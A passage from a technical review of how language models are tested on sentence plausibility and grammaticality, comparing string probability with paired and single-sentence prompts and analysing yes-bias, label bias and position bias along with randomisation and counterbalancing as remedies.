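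### Four prompts on the same sentences

In their first experiment, Kauf and colleagues compared single-sentence and paired prompts with string probability on the same material. The experiment is from 2024 and covers only the small models from their second experiment (Mistral, Falcon and MPT), again in base and instruction-tuned versions, so it is useful mainly for comparing formats.

The sentences came from two datasets, EventsAdapt and DTFit. EventsAdapt has 391 items, which Kauf and colleagues split into two groups. In one, swapping the participants makes the event impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". In the other, both participants are people and the swap only makes the event unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". Each EventsAdapt item also has passive versions. DTFit has 395 items in which the object changes, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle".

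String probability gave similar results for all three model families. The plausible sentence had the higher probability in 93% to 97% of the impossible-event items, 91% to 93% of the DTFit items and 71% to 82% of the unlikely-event items. People's average ratings were higher for the plausible sentence in 100%, 99% and 95% of these items, respectively. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four prompts. Mistral's results varied with the prompt, for example on the unlikely-event items.

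| Measure | What the model saw | Chance | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | Each sentence, with no question | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Sentence Choice I | Both sentences: "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Sentence Choice II | A definition of plausibility, then one sentence to judge, yes or no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likert Scoring | One sentence: "How plausible is this sentence?", from 1 to 7 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
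| Sentence Judgment | One sentence: "Is this sentence plausible?", yes or no | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Only the first prompt shows a pair of sentences, since Sentence Choice II, despite its name, doesn't offer a choice between sentences. With the first prompt, the tuned Mistral scored 0.84, higher than its string-probability score of 0.73 and about the same as the base model's 0.82. With the other prompts, it scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same items.

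Scores on Sentence Judgment and Sentence Choice II are hard to compare because their chance levels differ. Sentence Judgment counts an item as correct only if the model accepts the plausible sentence and rejects the implausible one. Random guessing would do this a quarter of the time, so the tuned model's 0.46 is well above chance, while the 0.50 on Sentence Choice II is not. A model that always gives the same answer would score zero on Sentence Judgment, so the base model's 0.14 suggests a strong preference for one answer.

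The stated chance level for the rating scale is probably too high. Kauf and colleagues count an item as correct when the plausible sentence gets the higher number, so a tie counts as incorrect. Two numbers drawn at random from 1 to 7 are equal one time in seven, so the plausible sentence would get the higher one three times in seven, or 43% of the time. The base model's 0.46 is therefore about what guessing would give, and the tuned model's 0.61 is somewhat further above chance than it appears.

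The experiment does not isolate the effect of pairing, because the prompts also differ in wording and answer format. The printed example of Sentence Choice I puts the plausible sentence first. If every item did so, a bias toward the first option would have raised the 0.84. Hu and Levy, and later Pasternak, also found that models did better with pairs than with single sentences, so the advantage for pairs is not unique to Mistral.

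### The dispute over yes-responses

A preference for "yes" was central to an argument about whether language models know grammar at all. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT), "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The 80 sentences covered eight phenomena, including adjective order and centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. Half were grammatical, and each model judged every sentence ten times.

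The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time and were right 57.2% of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Because the two kinds of sentence were equally common, the "yes" rate and accuracy of each model together reveal how often it accepted each kind:

| Model | "Yes" overall | Accuracy | "Yes" to grammatical | "Yes" to ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | about 69% | about 51% |
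| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | about 95% | about 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57.0% | about 82% | about 68% |

All three models accepted grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, but only by 11 to 18 percentage points. For text-davinci-003, the preference for "yes" may hide a better ability to tell the sentences apart, since both of its acceptance rates are near the top of the scale. That explanation works less well for text-davinci-002, whose rates had plenty of room to differ.

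The answers were also unstable. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more common answer. When Dentella and colleagues kept only the more common answer for each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%, so random variation did not cause the bias. The 80 people who judged the same sentences gave more stable answers and were much more accurate on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

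Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests more than grammar, because a model must also know what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a counterpart for each sentence that differed only in the feature under test, and compared the probabilities that the two davinci models assigned to the two strings. The grammatical sentence was more probable in all or nearly all pairs for every phenomenon except centre embedding, on which people scored only 47.1%. The more probable a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more people accepted it.

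They also disputed the answer key. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as ungrammatical.

Their last objection was that people had been told to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models had answered freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same C-or-N instruction, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model but text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still performed near chance, so removing the bias in text-davinci-003 did not reveal an ability to judge single sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were not in the original study, scored higher than people on single sentences.

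Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that people had judged sentences one at a time while the models had the benefit of pairs. They found that the string-probability threshold that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 60% correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, which made it about as accurate as the original prompts. They also criticised the coding of the C-or-N replies for counting "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of C.

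Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) argued in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* that if a model needs a comparison to tell good sentences from bad and people do not, the two already differ. They accepted that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better, but noted that the test sentences were online by then and might have influenced the models.

The two sides answered different questions. Dentella and colleagues showed that three early models gave unreliable judgments when asked directly. As the invented table illustrates, a bad judgment does not show that a model lacks the underlying distinction. The string probabilities showed that the davinci models had that distinction for most of these phenomena, but not that the models could report it. The 2024 survey *Language Models as Models of Language* likewise concludes that the negative results "should be strongly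 qualified" in light of the minimal pairs.

The rejoinder is right that a relative score for models and an absolute judgment from people are not directly comparable. Its threshold test is weaker evidence about grammar because, as noted earlier, sentences differ in how probable their messages are. Hu and colleagues add a mathematical reason in their work on string probability. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most one, so no more than $1/p$ strings can have a probability of $p$ or higher. A language with no longest sentence has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than any given ungrammatical string with a probability above zero. This argument applies to string probability but not to length-normalised scores.

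In their 2024 reply, Hu and colleagues used pairs only to compare string probabilities, and their prompts showed one sentence at a time. Qiu and colleagues collected forced choices from a ChatGPT version from the same month as the one Dentella and colleagues tested, so their results give some idea of how prompting with pairs might have turned out. The 88% result suggests that the format mattered a good deal, although the sentences were different and may have been easier.

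The objection that people need no comparison is also weaker for likelihood than for grammar. English speakers can call a sentence ungrammatical without seeing another, but people, like models, have no obvious cut-off for calling a sentence likely. Nearly every individual sentence is improbable, so it is more natural to ask whether one is likelier than another.

### Yes-bias in other models

Not all later models favour "yes". *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe" on questions about medical research, which raised their scores because "yes" was disproportionately often the correct answer. Newer models had a weaker bias and so scored lower. A yes/no test with unequal numbers of each answer can therefore raise the scores of models biased towards the more common answer.

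Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a shift the other way. He gave five models, including GPT-4o, legal texts with a neutral question, such as whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void", and then asked about the first option as a yes/no question. On the English texts, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option. Out of 3,394 answers to each form, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times and answered "no" 2,145 times. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

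Braun concluded that the models favoured the word "no" whatever it meant, because "no" was also frequent when he asked whether they disagreed. His counts don't fully support this. Answering "no" to the disagreement question means choosing the first option. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times under the neutral question, but answered "no" to the disagreement question only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. The models therefore chose the first option less often under both the yes/no and disagreement questions than under the neutral one. The neutral question always listed that option first, so a preference for the first position could explain part of the difference.

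### When a comparison creates a preference

Pairing removes the threshold, but it forces the model to choose even when there is no basis for a choice. Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers know this problem. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models two responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, one of them in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style. They told the models to consider only the formatting and allowed them to declare a tie.

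They declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the two scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases. These ties were correct because the responses were equal on the stated criterion, though a coarse scale also makes ties easier by hiding small differences, whether or not they are real.

In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues took the response that a grader had ranked lower and rewrote it in one of the three styles. The grader then ranked the rewritten response higher in about 35% of paired comparisons, compared with 9% when it scored the responses separately. This test had no answer key, so some of the rewritten responses may really have been better.

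Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that comparing answers strengthened graders' preference for long or authoritative ones. To counter this, they had the model reason about each answer separately before comparing the two. This method did better on a standard benchmark than separate grading alone, which suggests that the comparison still added something useful.

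A model asked to choose between two equally likely sentences may similarly pick the more formal one, or the one with the more familiar name. A researcher can estimate this bias by including pairs that should be tied and checking how one-sided the answers are.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) studied such forced preferences in tests of social bias. With a single-item prompt, the researchers might ask a model whether a school should hire Mary as a mathematics teacher. With a comparative prompt, they might ask whether the school should hire Mary or James, and nothing in the prompt favours either candidate. The main analysis covered ten open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers presented each comparison in both orders and collected 25 replies per prompt.

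They measured the difference between the rates at which a model favoured the two groups, where 0 means equal treatment and 1 or −1 means the model always favoured the same group. On most tests, asking the model to compare produced much larger differences than asking single questions. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B had to give an advantage to either a man or a woman, the difference was 0.77 in favour of women, but about zero when it considered each person separately. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer, the two formats no longer differed significantly.

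Step-by-step reasoning accounted for much of the effect. Without it, Llama's difference fell from 0.77 to 0.24, and most other differences shrank too. Letting a model reason before it chooses between two sentences may therefore make its preference stronger but no better justified.

Marcuzzi and colleagues interpret the comparisons as revealing preferences that single questions miss, whereas Tripathi and colleagues treat the extra preferences as errors. The choices alone don't show which interpretation is right. For sentence likelihood, a researcher using an open model can partly check by seeing whether the model also assigns the two strings different probabilities.

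Adding a neutral option helped unevenly. On some tests the models chose it more than 90% of the time, and on others hardly ever. Marcuzzi and colleagues describe its effect on the remaining answers as marginal, but their figures show the imbalance changing by at least five percentage points in 23 of 50 model-test combinations, up in some and down in others.

Some models wrote that they were choosing at random. To check, the researchers took the cases in which a model said this in its replies to both orders, and counted how often it chose the same person or group both times. Random choice would give 50%. The figure was above 55% in 45 of the 50 combinations and reached 100% in one. In the other five it was below 45%, which suggests a preference for a position or label.

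A figure above 50% rules out an even coin toss, whatever the model wrote about its method, but it does not mean that the model always makes the same choice. A model that independently picks one group 80% of the time would repeat its choice in 68% of swaps, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

Searching for keywords is a crude way to find claims of randomness, so Marcuzzi and colleagues also told the models explicitly to answer at random. Most still showed clear preferences. On a test that asked who was more likely to have made a toxic statement, a Llama-based DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters had a difference of 0.97 toward men, compared with 0.98 without the instruction. A few models came much closer to zero on several tests, but this doesn't prove that they chose at random, because a model that always answers "A" also averages zero across both orders.

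## Label bias and position bias, and how to tell them apart

A forced choice needs no threshold, but the two sentences need labels and an order, and either can bias the model's answer. Label bias is a tendency to answer with a particular label, such as A, whatever it stands for. Some papers call it token bias, because the label is the token the model has to produce. Position bias is a tendency to choose the option in a particular position, such as first, whatever its label or content. The term "selection bias" usually covers both.

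Nearly every forced-choice prompt lists option A first and option B second. If a model answers "A" on 70% of pairs when A is the better sentence in only half of them, it may be biased toward the letter A (label bias) or toward the option listed first (position bias). A researcher can tell which only by listing B before A in some of the prompts.

### A model with three terms

Suppose a model has to choose between sentence $S$ and sentence $T$. The log-odds of choosing $S$ are the logarithm of the probability of choosing $S$ divided by the probability of choosing $T$, so zero means no preference. A simple model of the biases adds three terms:

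$$\log \frac{P(\text{choose } S)}{P(\text{choose } T)} = d + \lambda x + \pi y$$

Here $d$ is the preference for $S$ itself, $\lambda$ is the label bias, and $\pi$ is the position bias. The variable $x$ is +1 if $S$ has the label A and −1 if it has the label B, and $y$ is +1 if $S$ comes first and −1 if it comes second.

The table shows the four possible arrangements for $d = 1.0$, $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\pi = 0.5$.

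| Label of $S$ | Place of $S$ | Log-odds of choosing $S$ | Probability of choosing $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 | 95% |
| A | Second | 1.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 | 88% |
| B | First | 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.0 | 50% |
| B | Second | 1.0 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1.0 | 27% |

A researcher can recover all three quantities from the four log-odds alone. The mean of the four log-odds is 1.0, which is $d$. The log-odds average 2.5 when $S$ has the label A and −0.5 when it has the label B, and half the difference is 1.5, which is $\lambda$. They average 1.5 when $S$ comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, and half that difference is 0.5, which is $\pi$.

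The usual layout supplies only the first and last rows. In those rows $x$ and $y$ are equal, so the two biases merge into a single term, $(\lambda + \pi)x$. The researcher can work out from 3.0 and −1.0 that $d$ is 1.0 and that the biases add up to 2.0, but a pure label bias of 2.0 would give the same two numbers. The biases can also cancel out. With $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\pi = -1.5$, the usual layout shows no bias, although the model is strongly biased toward both the letter A and the second position.

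The same two rows show when bias changes an answer. At temperature zero, this model chooses $S$ in the first row and $T$ in the last. The answer changes like this whenever $|\lambda + \pi| > |d|$, so a bias too small to change the answer on an easy pair can still change it on a close pair.

If the interface returns no log-probabilities, the researcher can estimate the log-odds by asking the same question many times at a temperature above zero. If the model chooses $S$ in 44 of 50 replies, for example, the estimated log-odds are about 2.0. If all 50 replies agree, the researcher learns only that the log-odds are large in magnitude.

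### Testing whether the biases add up

The model assumes that the two biases do not affect each other. The four arrangements can test this assumption, because moving $S$ from second to first place should raise the log-odds by the same amount under either label. In the example, the increase is 1.0 under both labels, from 2.0 to 3.0 under A and from −1.0 to 0.0 under B. Chat models may fail this test, if only because a list that starts with B is unusual. Labels with no natural order, such as two arbitrary pairs of letters, avoid that problem.

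Using one $\lambda$ and one $\pi$ for a whole set of pairs also assumes that the biases are the same for every pair. A researcher can check this by sorting the pairs by the size of $d$ and estimating the biases separately for close pairs and easy pairs.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran a check of this kind on seven open models. They asked each model to choose between two investment portfolios, labelled A and B in the usual order, and modelled the log-odds as a function of the portfolios' returns and risks plus a constant bias. This constant corresponds to $\lambda + \pi$. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.59 on one set of portfolio pairs and 0.56 on a random set. For Qwen 3 8B, it was 0.30 on the first set and −0.97 on the random one, so the direction of the bias depended on the pairs. They recommend reading the constant as an average over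 the pairs tested.

Giving the model the same option twice makes $d$ zero, which may make bias easier to measure, but the result may tell us little about the bias on real pairs because two identical options make a strange question. Buchanan and Foster also ran this test, and scored each model on an index where 1 means that both labels got the same probability. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.0000. At a temperature of 1, that score implies log-odds of more than 10 in favour of one label, whereas the model's average bias on ordinary pairs was only about 0.6.

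### Measures of bias

Most studies report simpler measures that need only the model's choices and sometimes an answer key. Suppose a researcher shows a model 1,000 pairs of sentences in both orders, always labeling the first sentence A and the second B. The model chooses the correct sentence both times on 800 pairs and the wrong sentence both times on 40. It answers "A" both times on 120 pairs and "B" both times on the other 40.

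| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A answers | 54% | Changes towards A and towards B cancel out |
| Spread of recall across options | 4 points | Needs an answer key, and changes can cancel out |
| Divergence from uniform choice | 0.003 | Changes can cancel out, and the number is hard to interpret |
| Rate of changed answers after a swap | 16% | Gives no direction, and includes random changes |
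| Permutation bias metric | 0.04 | Needs probabilities, and gives no direction |

The recall of A is how often the model answers "A" when A is correct. Here it is 92%, and the recall of B is 84%. Their standard deviation, called RStd in the literature, is 4 points. The divergence compares the model's shares of A and B answers, 54% and 46%, with an even split. It equals $\sum_i f_i \log(f_i / 0.5)$, where $f_i$ is the share of answers that go to option $i$, and it is zero when the split is even.

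*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) introduced the permutation bias metric to capture changes in confidence as well as changes of answer. The metric is the variance of each option's probability across all possible orders, averaged over the options. The value of 0.04 in the table assumes that every probability is 0 or 1. With the log-odds from the three-term example, $S$ has a probability of 95% in one order and 27% in the other, which gives a variance of about 0.12. If $d$ were 6.0 and the biases stayed the same, the metric would fall below 0.0001. Like the rate of changed answers, the metric depends on how close the options in each pair are as well as on how biased the model is.

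The share of A answers also combines two factors, as Ok, Park and Lee (2026) proved in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. When the model picks the same sentence both times, the pair contributes one A and one B, so only pairs with changed answers can make the split uneven. With two options, the distance of the A share from 50% equals the rate of changed answers multiplied by the distance from 50% of the A share among those answers. In the example, 16% of pairs change and 75% of the answers on those pairs are A, which is 25 points above 50%. The overall A share is therefore 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, or 4 points, above 50%. A model that changed its answer on only 8% of pairs, but always answered "A" on those pairs, would have the same 54% share. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both factors, together with accuracy.

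The rate of changed answers needs a baseline, because some answers change even when the prompt does not. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a replication of political science studies, a decision model called JEV chose a different statement after a swap in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner in 1.4% of cases, so chance explains little of the change after a swap.

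Without such repeats, the rate can be ambiguous. A model that ignores the sentences and picks the first one with probability $q$ will pick the same position in both orders with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is at least 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applied this reasoning to models that grade other models' answers. Gemma's choices reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a model that picks the first answer about 88% of the time. Qwen's reversed on 42.1%, which could come from random variation, a mild position bias or both.

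None of these measures separates label bias from position bias when the label A always comes first. To separate the two, the researcher has to calculate the measures on prompts that vary the labels and the order independently.

### Shuffling and removing the labels

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to separate the two biases in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions with up to five options. In one experiment, they shuffled the labels, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. Because any letter could then appear in any position, differences in recall between letters should reflect only label bias. In another, they removed the labels and had the model give the content of its chosen option, which should leave only position bias.

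For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the spread of recall was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. Removing the labels mostly reduced the spread by a similar amount for other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was a primary cause of selection bias, while position bias was irregular and depended on the model and task. For two Llama 2 models, removing the labels slightly increased the spread on some tests. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the two biases had been counteracting each other, as they do in the three-term model when they have opposite signs.

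Both experiments changed more than the bias they were meant to remove. Shuffling the labels made the prompt unusual, and gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. When the labels were removed, gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out a whole option instead of a letter, and Zheng and colleagues scored the open models by the length-normalised probability of each option. Part of the fall in bias may therefore come from the change in how the models answered or were scored.

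Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling with 11 open models and got inconclusive results. The spread of recall rose in some models and fell in others, by widely varying amounts. One explanation, based on the three-term model, is that removing position bias should reduce the spread when a model's label and position biases favour the same option, and increase it when they oppose each other. A small change in one model is therefore weak evidence that position hardly matters in general.

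Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no obvious order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter. They shuffled either the symbols or the answer texts while keeping the other fixed. Bias remained in both cases and changed unpredictably from model to model, so the familiar order of the alphabet is not its only source. They could not tell how much came from labels and how much from positions.

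Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, isolated label bias by giving five small open models a prompt with no question, in which every option was the word "choice". They averaged the probability of each label over all 24 label orders, and A had the highest average in every model. On real questions, GPT-2 answered "A" almost every time, but the accuracy of the two Llama models depended little on which letter was correct. A label bias measured without content may therefore have little effect on a model's answers to real questions.

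Solved examples in a prompt can introduce a further bias. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made multiple-choice questions from random words and chose the correct option at random. They put it in the same position in the five examples and the test question. Some open models scored above 95%, where guessing would give 25%, because they followed the pattern in the examples. Replacing the option letters with identical dashes and asking for the full answer lowered the models' median scores by 12.5 to 52 points, though a few stayed near 50%.

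### How large the biases are in recent models

By late 2026 researchers had measured these biases in many closed models, but mostly on exam questions and preferences rather than pairs of sentences. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, varied labels and order separately. In one test they asked models to pick any of four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, and changed the order in which the labels appeared. A version of Cohere's Command chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever it appeared, which is almost pure label bias. Grok 3 chose the first option in all 50 replies, whatever its label, which is almost pure position bias. Researchers could not have distinguished the two biases with the usual layout, because it keeps each label in the same position.

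Position bias can favour or disfavour the first option. Across 711 combinations of model, task and label set, Satla and Nagaraj found that the first option drew significantly more than its share of choices in 266 and significantly less in 211.

They also gave 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions in four forms: the original, one with new option labels, one with the options reordered, and an exact repeat. Subtracting the answer changes on the exact repeat from those on the relabeled or reordered form leaves the effect of the labels or the order.

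| Group of model versions | Extra answers changed by new labels | Extra answers changed by new order |
|---|---|---|
| 18 versions at temperature zero | 6.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 10 further versions at temperature zero | 11.8 points | 16.6 points |
| 13 versions with no temperature setting | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

Labels and order had effects of roughly similar size, so neither bias is negligible in the first two groups. The small effects in the third group cannot be attributed to the temperature setting, because that group contains different models.

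Comparing accuracy alone would have missed some of these changes. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after Satla and Nagaraj changed the labels, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. In an exact repeat, only four answers changed.

Other studies keep the labels in order, with A always first, so they measure the two biases together. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each MMLU question through positions A to D and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. For GPT-5.2 in English, the gap was 3.6 points both when the model answered directly and when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the step-by-step prompt in Chinese, the gap was 20.8 points, so a result for English may not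 hold for another language.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. Their evidence comes mainly from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose gap averaged 20.7 points over four styles of English prompt. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 averaged 4.4 and 4.6, slightly above the 3.8 of the far smaller Qwen3-32B.

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on questions from Chilean teacher exams. Some models did worse when the correct answer was D. Since D was also the last option, the researchers note that they cannot tell whether the models avoided the letter D or the last position.

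Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, reported small effects in ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical questions. They put three solved examples in the prompt, all with B as the correct answer, and checked whether the models then favoured B, rather than swapping a question's options and counting the changed answers. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. This is good evidence that these models resist the kind of pattern that Nowak and colleagues found in open models, but weaker evidence that position has no effect. Gemini's accuracy was 7 points below its baseline when B was correct and 10 points above when another option was correct. This gap is sizeable, but it runs against the pattern in the examples and comes from few questions.

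### Close pairs

Exam questions probably understate the problem for sentence likelihoods, because a model that knows the answer has a large $d$. Buchanan and Foster found that the effect grows as the options get closer in value. They showed models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, which means that position or label decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the portfolio with the better return was also riskier, and in 42% where the model valued the two about equally.

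Ok and colleagues found the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks with 41 open models. Changed answers were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities, and this held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order.

Closed models also change many of their answers when the options are swapped and there is no correct choice. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models replied with one letter to choose which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the options changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5. On a scale from 0 for no position bias to 1 for always choosing the same position, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.07 and Claude-Sonnet-5 0.45. GPT-5.6-Terra's changes must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at its share of A answers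 would have concluded that swapping the options barely affected it.

Models also often chose the same position in both orders when they judged which of two summaries was better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, with no option to declare a tie. The share of pairs on which a model chose the same position twice ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

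### Reasoning before the answer

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning removes the bias. Li and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts reduced it in most models on English exam questions, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased in its thinking mode. DeepSeek-V4's gap fell from 8.1 points to 1.5 with a step-by-step prompt, which left little for its thinking mode to improve.

Buchanan and Foster found the opposite with portfolios. When they told four small open models to explain their reasoning first, the combined bias grew in magnitude in all four. It went from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.30 to −1.14 for Qwen 3 8B. Part of this growth may occur because a model that has just written a conclusion tends to give the matching label a probability near one, which makes all log-odds more extreme.

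That explanation does not cover *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), which counted changed answers on a test of social bias. A 9-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 40% to 67% of items, depending on the category, but on only 18% to 27% with thinking disabled.

Stronger reasoning models also show position bias. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. They often chose the original in only one of the two orders, and it was usually the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest biases. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it could usually find the flaw but still chose the flawed design in the other order.

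These results may mean that reasoning helps when it leads to an answer the model can check, because that makes $d$ larger than the bias. The exam questions have such answers, and so does the Gianna item, where the first sentence establishes who provided the receipt. Two plausible sentences about unrelated events have no such answer, so reasoning may reduce the effect of bias much less when a model compares them. The planted flaws fit this explanation less well, since a model could find them by reasoning and still be swayed by the order.

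## What randomising and counterbalancing remove, and what they leave

Researchers can seldom remove a bias from a closed model, but they can arrange the pairs so that the bias favours neither sentence on average. They can show each pair once and choose at random which sentence is option A (randomisation), or show each pair in both orders and combine the two answers (counterbalancing). Counterbalancing takes twice as many queries, but it also shows whether the model's answer changes with the order.

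### One presentation per pair

In the earlier example, the model's preference for the correct sentence is $d = 1$, and its label and position biases add up to $b = 2$ towards option A, the first in the list. The log-odds of a correct answer are $d + b = 3$ when the correct sentence is option A, and $d - b = -1$ when it is option B. If the model samples its answers from the corresponding probabilities, its accuracy depends heavily on where the researcher puts the correct sentence.

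| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct sentence always at A | 95% |
| Correct sentence always at B | 27% |
| Correct sentence at A or B by chance | 61% |
| Any arrangement, if the model had no bias | 73% |

Randomisation, which Oba and Sugawara used with GPT-5, rules out the two extremes. The bias can no longer raise a model's score systematically, but it can still lower it. In the example, the bias adds 22 points when the correct sentence is at A and subtracts 46 when it is at B, because the model's accuracy without the bias is 73%, which leaves more room to fall than to rise. A bias of any size pulls randomised accuracy towards 50%.

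Randomised scores can therefore rank models wrongly. A model with a stronger preference for the correct sentence, $d = 1.5$, and the same bias of 2 would score 67%. A model with $d = 1$ and no bias would score 73%, although it distinguishes the sentences less well.

The loss is worse if the model always gives its top answer, as it does at temperature zero. With $d = 1$ and $b = 2$ it prefers A in both arrangements, so it answers "A" every time and scores about 50%. A model that could not tell the sentences apart would score the same, so accuracy does not distinguish the two, although a count of the A answers would reveal the bias toward A.

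### Chance assignment and exact balance

Tossing a coin for each pair puts the correct sentence at A about half the time, but rarely exactly half. Over 300 pairs, the number at A has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{300}/2$, or 8.7 pairs. A model that always answers "A" is right exactly when the correct sentence is there, so its score has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points across random assignments. About one assignment in twenty would give it less than 44% or more than 56%.

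Exact balance removes this variation with no drawback. The researcher makes a list of 150 A's and 150 B's, shuffles it, and assigns one letter to each pair. The always-A model then scores exactly 50%. Scores also vary less for models that draw their answers at random. For the model with $d = 1$ and $b = 2$, the standard deviation falls from 2.8 points to 2.0.

Balance matters most in small groups. If a benchmark has 20 pairs for each grammatical phenomenon and coin tosses set the order, the always-A model's score on a single phenomenon would have a standard deviation of 11 points, so it is worth balancing within each phenomenon as well as overall. It also helps to give every model the same assignment, because otherwise two models that both always answer "A" could differ by several points by chance.

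The shuffle is still necessary because alternating the correct sentence between A and B might line up with a pattern in the stimuli. For example, if each original item in a file is followed by a version with the names switched, alternation would put the correct sentence at A in all the originals and at B in all the switched versions.

### Averaging the log-odds over both orders

Counterbalancing can recover the preference itself if the researcher can see the probabilities of the two labels. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, scored forced choices in this way. Let $p_1$ be the prompt that lists sentence $S$ as option 1, and $p_2$ the prompt that lists it as option 2. The order-averaged log-odds are

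$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{"1"} \mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"} \mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{"2"} \mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"} \mid p_2)}\right]$$

Both terms are log-odds of choosing $S$. In the example they are 3 and −1, and their average is 1, which is $d$. The bias is added in one term and subtracted in the other, so it cancels in the average. The researcher doesn't need to know how much of the bias came from the label and how much from the position, because both parts change sign when the sentences swap places.

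*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* adds the log-probabilities of the correct label in the two orders and counts the pair as correct if the sum exceeds the corresponding sum for the incorrect label. The difference between the two sums is twice $\Delta$, so this always gives the same result as the rule above. For yes/no questions, the paper similarly adds the log-probabilities of "Yes" to the good sentence and "No" to the bad one, and requires the sum to exceed that for the reverse answers. A constant bias towards "yes" then cancels, just as a constant bias towards A does when the two orders are combined.

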